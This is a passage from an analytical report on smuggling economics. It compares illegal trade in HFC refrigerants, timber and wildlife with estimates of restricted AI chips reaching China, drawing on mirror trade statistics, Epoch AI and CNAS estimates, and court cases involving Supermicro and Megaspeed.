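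Weak penalties made the problem worse. In March 2018, Polish customs officers stopped three cars from Ukraine with HFCs hidden in their fuel-gas tanks. In the two confirmed cases, each load was worth €1,060–1,510. The drivers paid fines of 15–21 per cent of that value, and according to a Polish environmental group, the officers sent the cars back to Ukraine with the gas still in them. The drivers therefore lost only the fine and could try again.

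### Prices and counterfeits in 2025 and 2026

The trade has continued beyond the first price shock. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that European distributors paid roughly ten times as much for HFCs in 2025 as in 2014. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2024, and the quota will fall from about 43 million tonnes to about 22 million in 2027. Many supermarkets still depend on HFCs. A shop commonly needs 400–700 kilograms a year to refill its cooling system, and the system lasts about 15 years, so demand cannot adjust quickly.

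In 2025, EIA investigators posed as buyers in Italy and compared the prices they were offered with what service companies normally paid. A second test uses the cost of quota, which traded at an average of €16 per tonne of CO2-equivalent in the spring and summer of 2025. Multiplying this price by a refrigerant's global warming potential and dividing by 1,000 gives the quota cost of one kilogram.

| Refrigerant | Usual price per kg | Price offered to EIA per kg | Quota cost per kg |
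|---|---|---|---|
| R-404A, newly made | €80 | €38 | €63 |
| R-134a | €35 | €28 | €23 |
| R-449A | €55 | €52 | €22 |

Anyone who bought quota at the market price and sold R-404A at €38 would have lost heavily. Even a company with spare quota would have earned more by selling the quota and keeping the gas. The price is therefore good evidence that the gas was illegal. The R-134a is harder to judge, because a price of €28 would cover the quota and leave €5 for all other costs. The R-449A sold for nearly the full legal price, but the cylinder may contain a different gas.

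Since January 2025 the EU has banned servicing refrigeration equipment with newly made refrigerants that have a global warming potential of 2,500 or more. Reclaimed gas, which is recovered from old systems and cleaned, remains legal until 2030. Some sellers now evade the ban by labeling new R-404A as reclaimed. Others put it in cylinders marked as newer, patented blends such as R-449A, which gets them a higher price and disguises a gas that many shops are now afraid to sell. Buyers of these mislabeled cylinders receive a refrigerant with almost three times the warming effect of the one on the label.

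These counterfeits depend on a price gap between two products as well as between two countries, and on buyers being unable to tell the products apart by sight. Testing the gas reveals the difference, and sometimes inspecting the container does too. In October 2018, customs officers in Karachi examined a tank labelled as HFC-32 and noticed that it was not certified for that gas and that its temperature and pressure were wrong. A laboratory test showed that it held 18 tonnes of HCFC-22, an older ozone-depleting refrigerant, according to EFCTC's history.

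An Italian importer's representative told EIA's investigators that investing €200,000 in the trade would return about €500,000. If the €500,000 is sales revenue and the €200,000 covers all costs, the break-even seizure rate is 60 per cent without fines. A fine of 20 per cent of the goods' value, like the Polish ones, lowers it only to 50 per cent. The 2024 rules require each EU country to set its maximum fine at no less than five times the goods' value, and a fine of that size would lower the break-even rate to 10 per cent. These estimates rest on one trader's sales talk, and courts need not impose the maximum fine.

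Recorded HFC seizures in Europe rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to about 670 tonnes in 2024, with Italy reporting the most. EIA acknowledges that the rise could reflect more smuggling, more enforcement or both. Its figure for 2025 is lower, perhaps because governments report late. According to Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting*, countries worldwide voluntarily reported more than 320 cases, involving over 751 tonnes of controlled refrigerants, between April 2025 and the summer of 2026. In September, EFCTC (2026) described the illegal trade into the EU as still large and increasingly organised.

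Once a cylinder is inside the EU, its owner usually does not have to prove that it came in under a quota. Smugglers can therefore bring gas in through a country with weaker controls, often Bulgaria or Romania, and sell it anywhere in the bloc. In a 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hesse, 68 per cent did not know whether a quota covered their gas, and the regional government concluded that about a quarter of the R-134a in use there was illegal. As with CFCs, people smuggle HFCs because of the price gap, and their route depends largely on where customs controls are weakest.

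### What makes illegal timber profitable

A logger who breaks the law may gain from lower costs even if the timber sells at an ordinary price. According to the OECD, illegal loggers avoid the costs of replanting and of following environmental, health and safety rules. They often avoid taxes as well. Bribing an official can cost less than complying. The OECD cites an estimate that illegal timber is common enough to lower world timber prices by 7–16 per cent. Law-abiding companies therefore bear the extra costs and also receive a lower price.

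The illegal timber trade depends on a shortage of legal wood as well as on low prices. In some countries governments have subsidised sawmills and processing plants that need more wood than loggers can legally cut, so their owners have to buy illegal logs or leave machines idle. Foreign demand adds to the pressure on supply. China's wood industry imported more than half of its raw material when the OECD wrote, and China may have re-exported as much as 30 per cent of the timber it imported in 2007 as plywood, flooring, furniture and other products. A European who bought a Chinese table could therefore be the final customer for a tree felled illegally in a third country.

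Logs are also too bulky to hide in a car. Moving them in quantity takes roads, trucks, ships and paperwork, so the illegal trade depends more on corrupt or absent officials than on concealment. In Indonesia, for example, one estimate has the illegal share of logging rising from 57 per cent in 2000 to 94 per cent in 2003, despite government promises of reform. The OECD's explanation is that powerful people were taking the profits and that regional and central governments were competing for control. After a change of government and a nationwide enforcement campaign in 2005, the share fell to perhaps 40 per cent in 2006.

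Indonesia had already banned log exports in late 2001, which should have made smuggled logs more valuable abroad. Illegal exports to China were as high as a million cubic metres that year and fell to about 120,000 a year only after the 2005 campaign. Illegal timber offers a price gap or cost saving almost everywhere, so differences in enforcement do more to explain why the trade surges in one place and collapses in another.

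### Measuring smuggling with mirror statistics

The figures for Indonesian exports come largely from mirror statistics, the comparison of two countries' trade records that Fisman and Wei used for Hong Kong and China. The method rests on a simple identity:

recorded imports − recorded exports = goods missing only from the export records − goods missing only from the import records + errors

Timber smugglers usually break the law of the exporting country, so their goods tend to be missing from its records, and recorded imports exceed recorded exports. HFC smugglers break the law of the importing side, so recorded exports exceed recorded imports. Goods that smugglers hide at both ends appear in neither set of records, so comparing the two doesn't detect them.

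Indonesian and Taiwanese records of trade in ramin, a threatened tropical hardwood, can be compared directly because each country had a customs code for sawn ramin alone. In 1998, Indonesia recorded exports to Taiwan of 660 tonnes, while Taiwan recorded imports from Indonesia of 1,987 tonnes. In 1999, Indonesia's figure fell slightly to 611 tonnes, while Taiwan's quadrupled to 8,126. The OECD attributes most of the discrepancy to illegal logging and smuggling during Indonesia's economic and political crisis. Differences in measurement might explain a discrepancy of 10 or 20 per cent, but they are unlikely to explain why over 90 per cent of the wood Taiwan recorded in 1999 is missing from Indonesia's records.

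Indonesia placed ramin under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) in 2001, after which exporters needed permits. From 2005 to 2007, CITES countries recorded exports of 6,333 cubic metres of ramin to Taiwan, and Taiwan recorded imports of 6,031. The near match suggests that smuggling to Taiwan had become much rarer, unless smugglers had started to declare the wood as another species.

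Most of the discrepancy in mahogany trade records had innocent causes. Blundell and Rodan (2001), whose study the OECD summarises, compared American customs data for 1997–99 with CITES permits and found far more mahogany in the customs data. Much of the difference came from changes to shipments after officials had issued the permits, copying and unit-conversion errors, and other woods recorded as mahogany. About 10 per cent of shipments still seemed to have entered without the required permits, but American authorities later concluded that customs officers had cleared most of these by mistake soon after the rules came in.

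Comparing permits with imports can also miss smuggling, because a trader may ship less than a permit allows, or nothing. Suppose exporters hold permits for 100 cubic metres and legally ship 60. If smugglers send another 40, the importing country's total will still match the permits.

The Tanzanian case shows how to rule out some innocent explanations. For 2003–05, the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC found that China had recorded ten times as much timber from Tanzania as Tanzania had legally exported there. The difference was almost 100,000 cubic metres, worth up to $40 million. However, the Tanzanian figure was an estimate that assumed 60 per cent of the country's timber exports went to China. Tanzania's customs service had also recorded some of the timber missing from the forestry department's figures, so not all of it had left in secret.

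Records for 2007 were better, and they showed opposite discrepancies for logs and sawn timber. Tanzania's export figures included none of the logs that China recorded as Tanzanian. For sawn timber, China recorded 30 per cent less than Tanzania did, possibly because Tanzania was re-exporting wood from Mozambique that China counted as Mozambican. Some logs might also have been recorded as sawn timber.

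India and the United Arab Emirates also recorded more logs arriving from Tanzania than Tanzania recorded sending them. India reported 8,501 cubic metres, against Tanzania's 5,226. They should have recorded fewer if the other innocent explanation were right, that Tanzania had legally exported logs to them and traders had then sent the logs on to China. The OECD concluded that traders may have smuggled about 21,000 cubic metres of logs, worth $10 million, to China, India and the Emirates that year. It did not rule out that India and the Emirates were also transit points.

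False declarations of origin can hide illegal trade from anyone who compares only two countries' records. After Indonesia banned log exports, the discrepancy between Indonesian and Chinese records of their log trade shrank rapidly. Over the same period, China began to record far more logs from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded exporting, because traders were passing off Indonesian logs as Malaysian. Traders selling to the United States had little reason to hide the origin of their logs, since importing them broke no American law at the time, and American customs recorded more than $600,000 of Indonesian logs in 2002. AI chips in China were in a similar position, in that a buyer could lawfully own what someone else had unlawfully exported.

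The same errors affect the refrigerant figures. In 2001 Thailand recorded 2,595 tonnes less CFC from India than India recorded sending, but 1,345 tonnes more from China than China recorded sending. If Thai officials mistook Indian gas for Chinese, that would explain about half of the apparent shortfall from India. The internationally shared customs codes for HFCs also cover some other chemicals, so Chinese and European totals may include goods that the quota does not restrict. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years by the exporting and importing countries.

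A single discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. The evidence is stronger when the discrepancy is very large, both countries use a specific code for the product, no neighbouring country or related product shows an opposite discrepancy, and the discrepancy shrinks after a crackdown. The ramin figures for 1998–99 meet most of these conditions, but the difference between Chinese and European HFC records (10 per cent in 2016 and 3 per cent in 2017) does not.

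### Wildlife without a legal price

CITES prohibits international commercial trade in about 1,100 species that are threatened with extinction. Many products from these species cannot be bought legally in any country, so there is no legal price to compare with the illegal one. Researchers often compare what the poacher receives with what the final customer pays instead. This markup is a different measure, because legal goods also cost more in a shop than at the farm. A smuggled parrot's markup has to cover food, transport and the birds that die on the way, as well as the risk of arrest.

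Pangolin scales in China are a partial exception. Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine prescribe the scales of pangolins, or scaly anteaters, for purposes such as relieving itching and helping mothers produce milk. International trade has been illegal since 2017, but China still lets licensed sellers use up government-verified stocks. *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior* (Midgette and Gore, 2026) cites prices of about $1,400 a kilogram in this regulated market and $450–650 in illegal markets in China and Vietnam. Illegal scales are therefore cheaper than legal ones, as smuggled CFCs were. China also cut the yearly quota for legal scales from 26.6 tonnes in 2015 to one tonne in 2025, leaving little legal supply for any remaining demand.

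### Who keeps the markup?

The people who kill or collect wildlife receive very little of the final price. In Nigeria, a poacher might earn $5–10 for a kilogram of pangolin scales, or 1–2 per cent of the illegal price in East Asia. Kenyan ivory poachers received almost $190 a kilogram in 2014, about 7 per cent of the $2,572 wholesale price in China. By 2018 they received about $52. At that price, the 100 tonnes of African ivory that reached the market each year would have earned poachers roughly $5 million, out of a gross illicit income that the United Nations estimated at $400 million.

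Traders in the middle of the supply chain take most of the markup, but the reasons differ between goods. Ivory requires organised hunting and large shipments, and it keeps for decades. DNA tests on 4,320 tusks from 49 seizures matched pairs from the same elephant that had travelled in different shipments. The results suggest that as few as three criminal groups exported most of Africa's illegal ivory. With so few rivals, these groups may be able to keep prices above the competitive level.

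Pangolin traders instead have power over their suppliers. A few buyers deal with many hunters, who often catch the animals by chance and have nobody else to sell the scales to. Many hunters earn more from the meat, and the scales were once waste. The gap between Nigerian and Chinese prices explains why traders ship the scales, but Midgette and Gore infer that changes in the price of scales may have surprisingly little effect on hunting.

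Succulents, fleshy plants that collectors prize for their odd shapes, have many small sellers who advertise online and send the plants by post or courier. The plants can rot or die of stress, so sellers cannot store them until prices rise, as ivory dealers can. Competition ought to keep profits lower here, though Midgette and Gore give no figures for what the people who gather the plants in the field earn.

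Nobody has separated the middlemen's profit from their costs. The markup has to cover bribes, false papers, lost shipments and dead animals. For some species, traders lose as many as 60 per cent of the animals in transit. At that rate they must buy two and a half parrots for each one that arrives, which raises the cost of a $20 bird to $50. That is a small part of the $1,000 that the OECD reports for such a bird in Europe or the United States, but transport and risk may account for much more.

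Because poachers receive a small share of the retail price, governments can also achieve only so much by pursuing them. Midgette and Gore assume that ivory retails for $4,500 a kilogram. If tougher patrols forced traders to double the $52 a kilogram they pay poachers, the extra cost would add about 1 per cent to the retail price, and few customers would notice. By the same reasoning, traders could outbid most development projects that offer poachers better-paid work.

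### Status, medicine and speculation

Some people want wildlife products for their rarity and high price. Economists call something a Veblen good if a higher price makes people want it more, usually because owning it displays wealth. A ban that raises the price of a Veblen good could therefore increase the quantity people want, whereas if demand were only inelastic, that quantity would still fall a little. In experiments with Vietnamese users of rhino horn, price influenced choices less than legality, prestige and origin did.

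Belief in a product's medical value also makes people loyal to it. Practitioners in China knew of substitutes for pangolin scales for some conditions, but generally did not think they worked as well. There is no scientific support for using the scales in Western medicine, so clinical evidence about alternatives may not persuade people who already believe in the scales.

Durable products also attract speculators. Ivory dealers can store tusks while enforcement is strict or prices are low. If they expect elephants to become scarcer, they may buy more now, even when nobody wants to carve or display the ivory. A high price may therefore reflect what dealers expect over the next decade.

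Midgette and Gore propose that these motives can form a loop, in which protection or overhunting makes a species seem more exclusive, demand rises and hunters take still more. They note that the most endangered succulents sell for three to five times as much as less threatened kinds, and that the pangolin trade seemed to grow for a time after the international ban. But scarcity raises prices even when demand stays the same, so the succulent prices do not show that rarity increased demand. Growing wealth in Asia could explain both rising prices and rising sales. Midgette and Gore describe the evidence as correlational.

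### Do wildlife prices track the trade?

Sources disagree about whether the price of ivory drives crime. The OECD treats ivory as a clear case of this, citing a price rise in Japan and China from $100 a kilogram in the late 1990s to $750 in 2007 and a rapid increase in illegal trade in 2006–07. Midgette and Gore see no strong evidence that poaching follows the price. The Chinese wholesale price fell from $2,572 in 2014 to $1,000 in 2017 and rose to $1,500 by 2020, while most sources describe poaching as low and stable. But their article also reports that prices and seizures both surged between 2008 and 2014, after a one-off legal sale.

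Both accounts could be right about their own periods. Growing demand and tougher enforcement can both raise the price, so separating their effects would require reliable counts of dead elephants or smuggled tusks. Such counts are rarer than price quotations, which are themselves few and noisy.

The succulent trade has grown sharply even though the plants are cheap. Threatened South African species sold abroad for about $1.25–2.50 a plant in data published in 1998, and for $7–12 in 2023. Seizures in South Africa rose from 58,779 plants in 2019 to 1,129,870 in 2023. A few dollars per plant is enough when a poacher can find the plants' locations in published research, collect hundreds of small ones and post them in shoe boxes. Most of those arrested said they got involved because of their economic circumstances. Wildlife traders in general run little risk of serious punishment, even where the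 law allows long prison sentences, so a small price gap can support a large trade.

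## How much restricted computing power reaches China?

Nobody has a direct count of the AI chips that smugglers have taken into China. Estimates are based on court cases, journalists' interviews with Chinese sellers, and trade records. The most detailed comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The group estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

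Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the amount smuggled from both the supply side and the buyer side, then combined the results.

### Chips leaving legal channels

Epoch AI listed the 2024 and 2025 diversion cases that prosecutors or journalists had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the H100-equivalents: servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000) and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore rental firm (111,000).

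Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI applied a general discount of about 20 per cent to account for this, and discounted uncertain cases further. For Supermicro, it assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it allowed for the possibility that none did.

It then scaled up the total to include undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that public cases cover about 25 per cent of the trade, which means multiplying by four. No estimate of the detection rate exists for chips, so it based this rate on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

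A rough version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after the general discount. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 610,000. A rate of 10 per cent gives 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 per cent gives 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, which is a guess, can therefore produce nearly that whole range.

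The detection rate differs from the seizure rate in the break-even formula. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can trace years of earlier deliveries, but the smuggler has already been paid for them. Authorities could therefore eventually detect a quarter of the trade while seizing hardly any of it.

### Chips on sale in China

Epoch AI made its estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38–150 sellers in 2024 and 20–200 in 2025, when journalists published less about them. It assumed that a seller handles 204–12,000 chips a year, and that final buyers arrange the import of about 18 per cent of smuggled chips without these sellers.

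The total for 2024 would have been under 8,000 chips if 38 sellers had each sold 204, and 1.8 million if 150 sellers had each sold 12,000. The simulation gives a narrower range because a market of that size is unlikely to consist entirely of very small or very large sellers. Its result for both years still runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000.

Some of the best evidence on sales comes from a July 2025 Financial Times article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. It estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of this. The reporters had read sales contracts and spoken to people who knew about the deals. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

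Those three months began when Washington restricted the H20. Epoch AI's figures cannot show whether the restriction increased smuggling, because its model partly assumes an increase. Epoch AI raised the model's ceiling on sales per seller during the H20 ban to 40,000 chips a year, to allow for a seller as large as Gate of the Era.

### Blending the counts

The simulation averages a value from the diversion count with a value from the resale count, giving more weight to diversion. Despite this weighting, the blended median is 660,000, closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000. This is because very high values lie much further from the median than very low ones do, so they raise most of the averages they enter.

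Averaging also narrows the range, because an overestimate in one count can offset an underestimate in the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors are independent. Here they are probably correlated, because several cases appear in both lists, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment. A range covering both counts would run from 180,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems too confident when the low end of its diversion count is 180,000.

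### Why the estimates differ

The trade appears to have grown quickly. In October 2023, the best guess of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands (CNAS 2023). In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate relied on press investigations and on 132 listings in three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the sellers' claims were probably unreliable.

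ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000. The same model's estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Supermicro case in March 2026, so a single indictment raised it by 30 per cent.

Epoch AI compared the medians:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
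|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The yearly figures do not add up exactly, partly because medians generally don't, and partly because ChinaTalk counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were older A100s.

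Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in compute. The compute gap is larger because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried better chips. It assumed mostly Hoppers in 2024, and in 2025 about half Blackwells, which the Financial Times had found to be widely available. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025 and that their total compute tripled.

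The three estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about sales per seller, and all three draw on much the same newspaper reports.

### Smuggled and rented chips as a share of China's compute

ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China gets from every source.

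| Source | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up 52 per cent of China's AI compute. In November 2026, Erich Grunewald, who had worked on the CNAS estimate, put their share at "almost half" in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

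Epoch AI says smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk puts the share at 16 per cent. Most of the difference comes from whether rented chips count as China's compute. Putting Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 into the table raises the smuggled share to 22 per cent, and then leaving out rented chips raises it to 33 per cent.

The estimate for rented compute is the least certain in the table. ChinaTalk added up the known overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, then applied a multiplier to account for those it had not found. The table's unit, the H100-equivalent, measures only calculating speed, so it undercounts the H20, which Chinese companies bought legally in huge numbers and which has enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well. The legal share of useful compute may therefore be larger than the table shows.

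If the estimates are roughly right, renting supplied more compute than smuggling. But Chinese buyers kept buying smuggled chips while they could legally rent similar ones in Malaysia.

### What the trade records show

Trade records can reveal smuggling that no prosecutor or journalist has noticed. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026), reported that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China.

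However, China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is going. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and a trader sends it on to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. This difference could explain the entire gap, even if every declaration were honest and every shipment legal. For example, if Taiwan sent $1 million of servers directly to China and another $74 million went there through other countries, China's reported imports would be 75 times Taiwan's reported exports.

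Legal AI chips can also widen the gap between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records. Licensed H200s pass through the United States for testing, so Taiwan would record them as exports to the United States, while China would record them as imports from Taiwan. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

Prices per unit are better evidence than the ratio. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000–450,000 each, after a sharp rise in 2026. Ordinary servers in the same category would lower the average, so many of the units were probably AI servers. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of that could be licensed H200s. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of these had reached the mainland by November.

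SemiAnalysis also has private data, from which Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. Grunewald notes that the servers in the Supermicro case, which held about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts could power up to 1.2 million chips, well over twice Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. Chips that arrived in 2026 may explain part of the difference.

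Malaysian records point more clearly towards smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Taiwanese servers passing through Malaysia would not explain the gap, because China's records should list them as Taiwanese. Servers assembled in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong could create a gap, but this one is over 80 per cent of the value China recorded, which is closer to the ramin case than to the small discrepancies for HFCs. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

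Falsely declared servers would be missing from Malaysia's export figures, and customs officers there have found some. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as computer components, worth S$16.7 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, describes another seizure that October. The two shipments total less than 0.3 per cent of the $11 billion that SemiAnalysis identified for the year. Officials elsewhere may have seized more, but these figures do not suggest a high seizure rate.

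Rising trade through a country is much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. But Malaysia was building large data centres at the time and needed servers for them.

Searches for individual shipments produce far smaller totals. *Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents it examined, and expects the true volume to be much larger.

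### Accusations and admissions

Few of the quantities in these estimates have been tested at trial. In its list of diversion cases, Epoch AI attributes only one quantity to a plea deal, the 1,776 H100s linked to a company called Hao Global. Those chips account for less than 1 per cent of the compute on the list.

The largest case to reach court concerns Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom they accuse of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

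The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company received. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the company's orders went there. Circumstantial evidence supports the broader allegation. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a little-known Bangkok firm, and Grunewald notes that Thailand's data centres total only a few hundred megawatts. OBON would have needed a large part of that capacity to run the servers.

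Smaller businesses also face charges. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to *5G CATS*, a paper on tracking chips (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Some of the servers contained gaming cards rather than data-centre chips. In this and similar cases, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years later.

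Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which has not been charged. The firm imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the firm in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed servers.

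Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but Grunewald notes that it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In November 2026 it said it was investigating its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), and announced an audit of its inventory.

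If every Megaspeed chip is accounted for, the total on Epoch AI's list of cases falls from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. The rough calculation above then gives 435,000 instead of 610,000, because each chip removed from the list also removes three undetected ones from the estimate.

Other allegations would raise the total. The Information reported that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, a number equal to about half of Epoch AI's estimate. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and Grunewald cautions that it is unclear how much these chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

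### Nvidia's changing position

In mid-2025 Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also argued that smuggled chips were a poor investment, and in a statement quoted by Gerut in May 2026 it called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. By October, after Blackwell chips were found in the network of state-owned China Telecom, the company was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

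Smuggled chips can be a small part of Nvidia's business and still matter to China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, which is about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute but about a third of the compute inside China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after meeting resistance when it tried to inspect equipment. He said the general counsel had made the decision and told him afterwards. He could not say whether Nvidia had informed the Commerce Department at the time, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). The resistance gave Nvidia grounds to suspect diversion while it was still denying that any evidence existed, though it does not prove that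 diversion took place.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). Nvidia has an interest in how the case turns out, so independent confirmation of where the missing chips went would be stronger evidence than Nvidia's own count.

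Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by November 2026 Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners renting out its chips overseas. Nvidia had also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### Russia and Iran

Some Chinese resellers also advertise to Russian customers. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, identifies several companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. These are only sellers' claims, and a company can advertise servers it can't deliver. The American parts that investigators have found in Russian weapons are mostly cheap, ordinary chips, which are far harder to control. The evidence for Iran is weaker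 still. Gerut lists it among the countries that American controls are meant to stop from getting advanced chips, but describes no sale of AI chips there.

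## Do prices in China's chip market fit the smuggling model?

Chinese traders quote prices for smuggled chips fairly freely, and journalists have collected them since 2025. If a price gap pays for the smuggling, the price in China should cover the American price plus the smuggler's costs and losses. It should also rise when enforcement tightens and fall when large shipments arrive.

### Prices from July 2025 to December 2026

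The best-documented product is a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either the B200 or the newer B300, which began shipping in September 2025. In July 2025 the Financial Times's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that B200 servers were selling for 3–3.5 million yuan, about 50 per cent more than similar products cost in the United States. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters on 30 April that the price of a B300 server had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million. In June, traders told the Financial Times that it was above 8 million, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*.

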